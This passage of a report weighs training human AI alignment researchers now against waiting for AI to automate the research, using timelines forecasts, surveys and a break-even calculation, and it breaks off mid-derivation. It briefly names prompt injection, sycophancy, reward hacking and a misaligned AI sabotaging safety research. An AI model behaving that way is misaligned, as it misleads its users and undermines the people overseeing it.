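# Whether to train human alignment researchers now or wait for AI to do the research

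## The decision and the two positions

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes security, misuse and governance. Many of the failures it deals with are easy to describe. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports work on ten of them, including sycophancy (a model drops a true answer because the user believes something else), prompt injection (a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it was only supposed to read) and reward hacking (a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task). Other problems are harder to define, such as how people could supervise a system whose work they can no longer follow.

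Day to day, much of this work looks like ordinary machine learning. A researcher picks a question, trains or tests a model, reads transcripts of its behavior and decides what the result means. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls this empirical alignment research. He separates it from conceptual alignment research, where experiments settle few questions and people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking them through. On research teams, according to *AI safety researcher career review*, researchers direct the program, while engineers build the systems and do the analysis the research needs.

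### How people enter the field

Aspiring alignment researchers often start with an introductory course or a university reading group, then do a fellowship, which is a few months of paid research under a mentor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship that pays fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Some fellows then take a first job at an AI company or a nonprofit, while others do a second fellowship or a PhD. Many people do the PhD before a fellowship.

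The time people take to enter AI safety work varies a lot. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, collects career stories. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finished his undergraduate degree in 2020, did a year of back-to-back internships and then got a job at Anthropic. The founder of Apollo Research read his first book on the subject in 2015, took two bachelor's degrees and a master's, began a PhD, and started Apollo after a fellowship in 2023. The grantmaker admits that the stories are partly cherry-picked, so they illustrate the range but are weak evidence about the average.

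The decision depends on the training lag, which is the time between starting to train someone and that person's first useful independent research. This lag is longer than the advertised length of a program. OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, but applications closed on May 3, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. The program lasts less than five months but ends about nine months after applications closed. Most programs take people only once or twice a year and open applications briefly, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Finishing a fellowship also doesn't make someone independent. MATS Research, which runs one of the main fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It heard that three months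 is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

### What automated alignment research means

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work, from running experiments to proposing ideas, with or without human direction. The best-known early statement of the plan is *Alignment MVP*, which Jan Leike wrote in 2022 while he worked on OpenAI's alignment team. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike proposed building an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to align more capable systems, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem by hand.

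He gave two reasons for thinking this could work. The field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organization turn money into research by buying computing power. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so a person could pick the best of a hundred or a million machine-made proposals. Leike did not require the system to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try more things in parallel. Carlsmith later defined an alignment MVP more exactly, as a system that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

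In 2023 OpenAI gave a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI by having AI do the research, a plan Leike explained on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Leading people in the field still disagree about how soon it will come and how far to trust it.

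Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP, which is a level of ability, from "hand-off", a situation in which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. The distinction matters to anyone considering training because AI could reach MVP level well before anyone accepts hand-off, and in the meantime a trained person might still have a great deal to do, or only a little.

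### The case for waiting

Someone who starts training this year and needs two years to become useful will need skills that are still valuable then, and AI systems are taking over the work quickly. Leike wrote that Anthropic's alignment researchers were coding mostly by hand at the beginning of 2025, and that a year later Claude Code, the company's programming agent, was writing almost all of their code. The argument for waiting requires only that AI can do a newcomer's part of alignment research, which is mostly running experiments on other people's ideas. The organizations that MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

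Training also takes up senior researchers' time. Each can mentor only a few beginners before the quality of the mentoring drops, and the interviewees named the shortage of such people as a major bottleneck. More funding cannot quickly increase their number. If time is short, a year of mentoring takes hours from the researchers whose time is most valuable, in return for help that may come too late.

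Funders can buy AI labor quickly, and it is already cheap. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour in model fees for each AI agent and $150 an hour for each experienced human researcher, so one human hour cost as much as about 37 agent hours. On all seven alignment failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after a first try, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, a funder who believes that agents will keep improving has a reason to save the money and buy this labor later, when each dollar will buy more of it.

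*Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical AI safety careers?*, a LessWrong post of June 2025, argues that there is little point in running a training program this summer if a system that solves alignment is going to arrive tomorrow. Its author also expects few jobs for managers of large groups of AI researchers, and thinks those jobs probably shouldn't go to rookies. The post assumes, without claiming it is true, that an AI can do alignment research safely and well enough to make human efforts obsolete. If that assumption is false, the case for waiting is much weaker.

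### The case for training now

Those who want to train people now can accept nearly all of these claims about speed and price. But they argue that cheap research must still address the right questions, and that someone must be able to tell when it is wrong.

A recent experiment in other sciences shows how quickly checking becomes the hard part. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of AI agents a short statement of scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that checking all of it would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking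 its output. People who can check therefore have more work than before, at least until machines can check reliably too. Parts of alignment research are probably harder to check than optimization theory, which is a large part of Carlsmith's worry.

People also seem to learn how to check work by doing it themselves. The MATS interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically and someone has to rewrite it later. They called research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope projects and drop bad ones without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Funders can save money now and spend it quickly later, but they can't develop researchers' judgment that quickly. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends the argument to the next generation of researchers.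 If a machine does in hours what takes a PhD student three years, institutions have a reason to hire fewer students, and eventually nobody has the deep knowledge needed to evaluate and correct the machines.

Another argument is less obvious but seems to me the best. Human science catches mistakes partly because different groups make different ones. A reader who replied to Leike's post pointed out that if most alignment research comes from one model or a few close relatives, the errors will tend to be the same everywhere, with no independent check to expose them. People who learned the field another way might catch those errors, but more copies of the model would not.

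People trained now can also help before AI is able to do the research, by producing work for it to build on. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a very incomplete line of human research lets people direct later AI systems better than they otherwise could. A commenter partly disagreed, guessing that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten, because it takes time away from work on current systems. Both the estimate and the argument are uncertain, and the argument applies more to people who already do research than to people who have yet to start.

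Much of the case for training shares that last weakness. It is fairly easy to show that experienced judgment will be valuable, but much harder to show that a beginner who starts this year will acquire it in time. The people reporting the need for talent also have a stake in it, though that doesn't make them wrong. MATS trains researchers, and it describes its findings as impressions from interviews. The Coefficient Giving essay comes from the team that pays for the training, and it doesn't discuss automated research. Most of the disagreement is about how long a beginner takes to become good and how much time there is.

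### Who is deciding

For a funder, waiting more or less means keeping its money invested and spending it later on computing, AI labor or the researchers who already exist. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, partly for field-building, meaning work that enlarges or improves the research workforce, such as courses, fellowships and career advice. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker on that team, argues that if you bring one equally talented friend into the field for life, you have roughly doubled your own impact. A funder can also split its money between training people now and waiting, and can spread the training money over hundreds of people, so that it hardly matters if any one of them turns out to have started too late.

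A research organization is limited by the attention of its senior staff, so waiting means leaving junior posts empty and letting senior people run agents instead of supervising beginners. Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The poll was about existing tools, so it is weak evidence about whom to hire next. Many organizations already wait in this sense. Those in the MATS interviews mostly hire people who need minimal supervision, because they can't spare anyone to train others.

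Someone considering the career can't save a year for later, so the fair comparison is between training and whatever else they would do with that year, perhaps an engineering job, policy work, or getting good at using AI agents. A funder can support hundreds of people, but this person has only one career and may not get into the field at all. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), describes several months of applying for AI safety positions, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

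People also differ in how much they still have to learn. Anthropic (2026) has opened a residency of six weeks to six months for professors, founders and senior engineers. It doesn't require a background in machine learning, on the theory that these people already know how to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing. If that works, a physicist who has run a laboratory for ten years faces a very different decision from a 20-year-old student.

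### What has to be estimated

Four quantities settle the choice, for all three of them.

The deadline is the date after which a newly trained person's own research adds little, because AI does it better or because the outcome is already settled. Nobody knows this date, so it has to be forecast as a timeline, which spreads probability over years. The training lag is the time someone needs to train before doing useful research. If the deadline is four years away, someone who needs one year of training can do three years of useful research before it, and someone who needs five can do none.

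Whether that second person has wasted the time depends on the residual value, which is a trained person's yearly contribution after the deadline as a share of their yearly contribution before it. If people only watch AI do the research, the residual value is zero. If they direct and check AI researchers, it could be large, and the extra years of training might even be what makes it large. The last quantity is the gain from waiting, which is the additional research that the same money, or the same year of someone's life, would produce if it went to something else or to the same thing later.

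No study found so far directly compares the return on a dollar or a year spent training people with the return on waiting, though a few models come close. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) models how fast a philanthropist should spend on safety research and on influence over AI development, given uncertain timelines and diminishing returns. It concludes that spending should probably be faster, and that spending just over 1% a year could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule. *How important are accurate AI timelines* extends this with a version in which the funder, at every moment, either builds capacity or "crunches", using it up on direct work. This resembles the choice between training and waiting, but the model counts training, hiring and financial investment alike as capacity. It therefore doesn't distinguish a trained researcher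 from a saved dollar, which is the difference in dispute.

Two papers from October 2026 examine the timing question for computing power rather than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers whether an AI developer should use its safety compute early or late in a rapid takeoff. In its scenario, a fixed 5% share provides twice as much compute after six months as at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that waiting is better only when stronger models make the research more productive and the knowledge gained early would have faded anyway. Even then, the harm from the unprotected period in between can outweigh the benefit. Something similar may hold for people, except that a person hired late, unlike compute bought late, has to learn the job first. Neither paper tests this, so the answer has to come from forecasts of the deadline,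 records of how long training takes and experiments on how much research AI can do unaided.

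## Setting the date that matters

People usually ask when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive, but the answer depends heavily on how they define it. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs such as construction and hairdressing, better and more cheaply than people. Someone deciding whether to spend two years learning alignment research needs to know how long their own research would be worth doing, rather than when AI could do physical jobs.

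That period ends at the deadline, which can arrive in two ways: AI overtakes them, or the outcome is settled. Either could happen first.

### Three dates and their order

The alignment date is when AI becomes able to do most alignment research. The capabilities date is when it becomes able to do most capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. The point of no return is the date after which people's decisions can no longer change the outcome. The deadline is the alignment date or the point of no return, whichever comes first. Reaching the capabilities date probably brings the other two closer, since AI that can improve AI should get better at everything else faster too, but it doesn't by itself make anyone's alignment research useless.

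The point of no return is the hardest date to identify. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, and lists this separately from the day when AIs are visibly in charge. People could therefore pass the point of no return without noticing. The post quotes an OpenAI employee who finds the phrase "humanity no longer in control" confusing, because some people use it to mean extinction and others a slow loss of influence.

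A trained person's work depends on whether AI can do most alignment research before the point of no return. Suppose the point of no return comes at the end of 2031 and someone finishes training at the end of 2028. If AI can do most alignment research by the end of 2029, this person gets one year of useful research of their own, then two years in which AI does most of the work and people may still direct and check it. The value of the training depends mostly on how useful they are in those two years. If AI can't do most alignment research until 2033, they spend all three years on their own research. So human research is worth most when the alignment date comes late. That order is also more dangerous, because the field gets little help from AI before the outcome is settled.

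### Why capabilities research may speed up first

Jan Wehner tried to forecast the order in which areas of machine-learning research will get a tenfold speedup from AI. With that speedup, a field would make as much progress in one year as it would in ten with today's tools. That could happen without AI doing all the work. He gives no dates, and says his conclusions would stay roughly the same for any speedup between 2x and 30x.

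He illustrates the stakes with two imaginary worlds. In the first, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research doesn't get its large speedup until 2032 because it needs new ideas that are hard to test. By then it is far behind. In the second, safety research speeds up in 2030, and people solve its key problems before AI can do much for capabilities.

Wehner's forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The safety areas include interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and AI control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do). He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI should speed up the area more. He based his own ratings on skimming papers and AI-written reports, then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight.

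Two factors count for more than half of the total. One is how easily researchers can tell that they have made progress. Capabilities areas average 7.5 on this and safety areas 3.4, because capabilities researchers can often watch a metric improve. The other is whether a field is limited by labor or by computing power, since extra AI labor helps less when computing power is the limit. Safety areas score higher on this, 8.1 to 4.5. These two differences nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining gap arises because capabilities research depends more on engineering and less on insight, because companies have more incentive to automate it, and because a misaligned AI might sabotage safety research in particular. The final averages are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

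The result is sensitive to the weights, as Wehner says. Doubling the weight on labor relative to computing power narrows the gap to about 6.0 versus 5.9. Anyone who thinks a chip shortage will hold back capabilities research has good reason to doubt his order. He spent about a week on the forecast, and he left out how easily each kind of work splits among many agents and where people would slow it down. He also allows that one jump in ability could speed up everything at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter less.

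One commenter raised a different objection. Once AI does well on most week-long tasks, researchers need even longer ones to tell whether a new model is better, which makes every test slow. Much alignment research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. If so, long tasks would slow capabilities research more than Wehner's scores suggest. He was willing to defer on that point, but said that feedback influenced him most.

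Newer evidence supports him on feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes half the time. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, the horizon is around 20 times longer than on the standard tests of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The expected gap, according to the post, was only about four times.

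The alignment date therefore differs between kinds of alignment research. In Wehner's scores, testing models for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78) rank well above alignment theory (4.04). AI's ability sets an earlier deadline for someone training to run such tests than for someone training in theory. But even if AI can't do a theorist's work for ten years, the point of no return may come sooner.

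In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that once AI could speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence would be years or months away unless people deliberately slowed down. He still thought a lot of research could be done in that time. In his simple model, a cautious developer stops advancing its AI when going further becomes too dangerous, and puts everything into alignment. Each month of lead over its competitors would then provide as much work as 15,000 researchers could do in 15 months.

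He said he had more or less made up the key input, that 100 tokens (fragments of words) of AI output are worth one second of a researcher's time. He also warned that if people had to supervise the research, their small number could cut the progress dramatically. The estimate is old, but if the gap lasts months, only people who have finished training when it opens can do anything in it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train supervisors later.

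### What the current forecasts measure

None of the best-known forecasts gives a date for alignment research alone. The closest is a target from OpenAI, with no probability attached. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company's aim of building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts several milestones on the way to fully automated research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, gave dates for an "automated coder", AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on a "superhuman AI researcher", AI good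 enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

A beginner's deadline could fall before or after this milestone. AI will probably beat a beginner before it beats the best researchers, which makes the deadline earlier. Two other differences could make it later. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, and people working with AI might still do better than AI alone for some time afterwards. It also covers AI research in general, and AI may well reach the same level in alignment research later.

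The November forecast gives a much earlier date than the group's previous ones, mostly because of one report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express, they found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They extrapolated from the speedup in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

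There are good reasons for caution. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it bears more on the capabilities date than on the alignment date.

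Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the benchmarks themselves. In OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts predicted. He thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. The Redwood Research post also finds that AI manages shorter tasks in real company work than on METR's tests, but only by a factor of two or three, and finds no sign that this gap is growing quickly. If Naam is right, the 2027 dates are too early. thezvi takes a middle position, putting the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away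 rather than a few months.

Broader groups of forecasters give later dates, though they answered before METR's report came out. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published its panel's answers in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one occupation is enough to delay the date.

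| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Made when, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | Company target, no probability |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | April 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have AI alone than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026, if nobody deliberately slows down much |
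| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026, same condition |
| thezvi | Humanity passes the point of no return | Possible but unlikely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI"; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026, if it happens before 2100 |
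| Survey of AI safety leaders | AI can do over 90% of 2025 jobs, including physical ones | 2033 (median year for a 50% chance) | February 2026 |

The forecasts about AI research fall in 2027 and 2028, while most of those about the whole economy fall in the 2030s or later. The research dates matter more to a trainee, so the deadline probably comes earlier than a typical AGI forecast suggests. But those dates come from a company with a stake in them and from a small group that has long expected fast progress. A deadline before 2029 and one after 2035 both deserve some weight.

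### What AI safety leaders expected in February 2026

The survey went to people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and other existential risks. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing was 2033, and the mean was 2034. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Among the 48 who gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Only 22% thought AGI was at least as likely as not to exist by 2030, but 73% thought so for 2035.

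Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. If the others would have done the same, the median for computer work, which includes alignment research, would be about 2030 to 2032.

The organizers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

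Some of the other answers complicate the case for training researchers. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent rather than money. But when the organizers asked respondents to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research. It ranked tenth of fourteen, behind advocacy and policy. The shortage these leaders describe may therefore not be mainly of technical talent. One respondent wanted field-building to focus on experienced people who could found and run organizations, and said that most existing fellowships work as internship programs for the AI companies.

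Attendees disagreed in their memos about whether automated alignment research is a plan or a prediction. Some treated it as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differs from building superintelligence and hoping for the best. The claim that AI will become good at alignment research is only a prediction. A plan also needs a reason to expect this well before the point of no return, such as developers reserving computing power for alignment research or stopping at a certain level of ability.

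Critics thought the sample was too narrow. One commenter said that the organizers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, put memos promoting some of those ideas on the reading list, and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invited group represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organizer agreed that the group leans towards certain views but doubted that the memos had swayed many answers, since many people probably replied before reading them. Another commenter named groups that the summit might miss, such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented.

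People who expect AGI to be far away are also less likely to become AI safety leaders. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, half of the answers for the median date of full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That survey is three years old and asked about a more demanding milestone, so it doesn't show that the leaders are wrong. But it suggests that the 59 leaders' answers understate how much informed people disagree. The leaders answered nine months before METR's report, and some of them will have changed their minds since.

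### How a slowdown would move the dates

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and allow something like an extra year or two for safety measures to catch up. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts deliberately leave out a slowdown. The project explained in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who uses them has to add the chance of a slowdown.

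Delaying the point of no return by 18 months helps some people a lot and others not at all. If that point is mid-2029, someone who finishes training at the end of 2028 gets six months of research. The delay would give them two years, provided that AI hasn't overtaken them in the meantime. Someone who finishes a PhD at the end of 2031 is too late either way.

The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its length. If developers stop improving their models before AI can do most alignment research, both the alignment date and the point of no return come later, and human researchers gain time to do their own research. If developers stop after the alignment date, people gain time to direct and check AI researchers, but their own research is already redundant. A selective slowdown could move the two dates apart. Finnveden's cautious developer stops building stronger models but keeps using its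 existing ones for alignment research. Wehner suggests a milder version, in which a company gives each new model to its safety researchers for a month before using it for capabilities research.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Companies would also need some way to check each other's pace. In November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic itself had sped up. Kokotajlo's group wants to go much further, with global rules that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports. A ten-year delay would leave time for a PhD, but it would need far more cooperation than anyone has secured so far.

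### Writing down a spread of dates

Nobody can look up their own deadline, but they can write down a usable estimate in an afternoon.

1. Define the event in terms of your own work. A workable version is "a research lead would rather give my project to AI agents than to me." Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did something similar with Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", turning it into a claim that events could prove true or false.
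2. Write down the chance that the alignment date has passed by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040, assuming no slowdown. Do the same for the point of no return. Use more than one method. The AI Futures Project worked from the speedup AI gives programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of task AI can do, and each forecaster then chose how much weight to give each method.
3. Combine the two. If you give the alignment date a 50% chance of passing by the end of 2029 and the point of no return 30%, the chance that your deadline has passed is somewhere between 50% and 80%. It would be 65% if the two were unrelated. Fast progress brings both closer, so the answer is probably nearer to 50%. It should still be above 50%, because on Wehner's account the point of no return could come first.
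4. Allow for being wrong. In August, Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model left out.
5. Treat a slowdown as a separate case. If you think there is a 30% chance of an 18-month delay, move 30% of your probability back by 18 months, instead of moving all of it back by five.
6. Date the estimate and note what would change it. New evidence usually narrows the spread, but a forecaster at the AI Futures Project expects that signs of slower progress could widen it, because the probability would then stretch over more years.

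The most common mistake is to plan on the median alone. Someone with a median of 2029 might choose a route that gets them working by 2028. But half of their own probability lies after 2029, some of it long after, and some lies before 2028, when they would still be training. The spread can be very wide even for someone known for short timelines. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195. thezvi warns equally against plans that need more time than a 2027 date allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

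People also confuse the most likely year with the median. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, the scenario that made 2027 famous. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to it explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* described how a similar error arises in any step-by-step story. Suppose that each of four steps most likely takes six months but takes a year on average, because some steps run far over. Adding the most likely lengths gives two years, but the average total is four.

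Agreement between forecasts can mislead too. Several of the methods in the November update start from the same METR estimate, so if it is wrong, they are all wrong. Forecasts can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was around 2030 before METR's report and is now 2027. Someone on a two-year training route will see several more revisions of this size before they finish, and some may move the dates later.

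## Calculating what a trainee is worth under different forecasts

Someone with a spread of possible dates for their deadline can use it to calculate how much better a slow training route must be than a quick one to justify the extra years. The calculation in this section is this report's own illustration. It uses round numbers and a simple curve, so it is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting anyone's career.

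### The basic calculation

Assume that the deadline is as likely to arrive next year as in any later year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the median is seven years, that works out to a 9.4% chance each year. The chance that the deadline has not passed by year t is then

exp(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / median.

This falls to 50% after one median, 25% after two, and so on.

Now compare a nine-month route, such as a short course followed by a fellowship, with a five-year route, such as a PhD. Assume for the moment that nobody does useful research during training, that everyone then works at a steady rate until the deadline, and that nothing they do after it counts. Someone with a training lag of L years can expect exp(−λL) / λ years of useful research, which is the curve above added up over every year after they finish. With a median of seven years, that is 9.4 years on the nine-month route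 and 6.2 on the five-year route. The second person has to get about 1.5 times as much done each year to draw level. This is the break-even multiplier, and in general

break-even multiplier = exp(λ × difference in lag).

The difference here is 4.25 years. The multiplier doubles each time the difference grows by one median, so you can estimate it without a calculator.

With a median forecast of 12 years, someone who does a fellowship can expect 16.6 years of research and someone who does a PhD can expect 13.0, so the PhD graduate would have to be 1.3 times as productive to do as much research in total. With a median of two years, they can expect 2.2 years and about six months, and the PhD graduate would have to be 4.4 times as productive. A good PhD could plausibly make someone 1.3 times as productive as a fellowship would, and maybe 1.5 times, but you would expect 4.4 times only if you thought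 the fellowship barely worked.

These figures are based on people working until the deadline, which is unrealistic when the deadline is far away. But limiting every career to 30 years makes little difference, raising the 12-year figure from 1.3 to 1.4 and leaving the two-year figure unchanged.

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, did a similar calculation. He used a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 9% chance of having already arrived and a 41% chance of arriving more than six years later. Dividing 41 by 91, the percentage chance that AGI had not yet arrived, gives 45%, so a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. The delay would be worth it if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective. Lawsen told readers not to trust the forecast that far, since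 nobody can reliably predict such things, and argued that the extra uncertainty flattens the probability curve and makes planning around a single year even less sensible.

### Ord's case for slow projects

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, defends Lawsen's point about uncertainty more fully in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that people should hold a wide spread of timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone who makes a narrow forecast is assuming that most of them are wrong. Many of these experts also give very wide ranges in their full forecasts. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

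He applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. His other examples of slow projects include completing a PhD, founding a research field and training promising students in AI safety. If someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

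That last figure is only a guess, but the formula shows roughly what it requires. With a 12-year median, an option that pays off in five years has to be 1.3 times as good as one that pays off immediately, and one that pays off in ten years has to be 1.8 times as good. Ord relies on his experience rather than data to judge whether people's options differ by that much.

He went further in Wiblin's July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He said a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. This argument is convincing for someone who might found a field, but less relevant to most people choosing between a fellowship and a PhD, because hardly any training route makes someone ten times as productive as the alternative.

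Slow routes do slightly better under Ord's forecast than under the simple curve. With a 12-year median, the curve gives a 10% chance that the deadline passes within 1.8 years and a 25% chance within five. Ord gives 10% within three years and about 20% within five. The curve reaches 90% after 40 years, and Ord's forecast reaches it after 100.

Ord's milestone probably falls later than a trainee's deadline. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, and he calls it the deadline for alignment. But AI could outperform junior researchers well before it could take over the world, so a trainee who uses Ord's median should move it earlier.

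Others expect faster progress. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* puts a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. With a median of five years, the simple curve gives 29% within two and a half, which is close to this forecast. The forecast raises the multiplier only to 1.8, compared with 1.3 for Ord's median. People who disagree strongly about when AI will arrive can therefore agree fairly closely about a PhD, unless one of them expects the deadline within two or three years.

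### What a growing field does to the answer

The calculation so far assumes that a year of research is worth the same whenever someone does it. Ord himself doubts this. He says AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

To put a number on it, suppose that returns to research are logarithmic. Ord describes this in a comment on another post as a common assumption about neglected work. It means that an extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to how much people have already done. Someone's research in 2027 helps in every world where the deadline falls after 2027, including those where it falls in 2028 and the field is still small. Their research in 2031 helps only in the worlds where the deadline is later still, and by then many others have done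 a lot of work too. With the simple curve, this reduces to one extra term:

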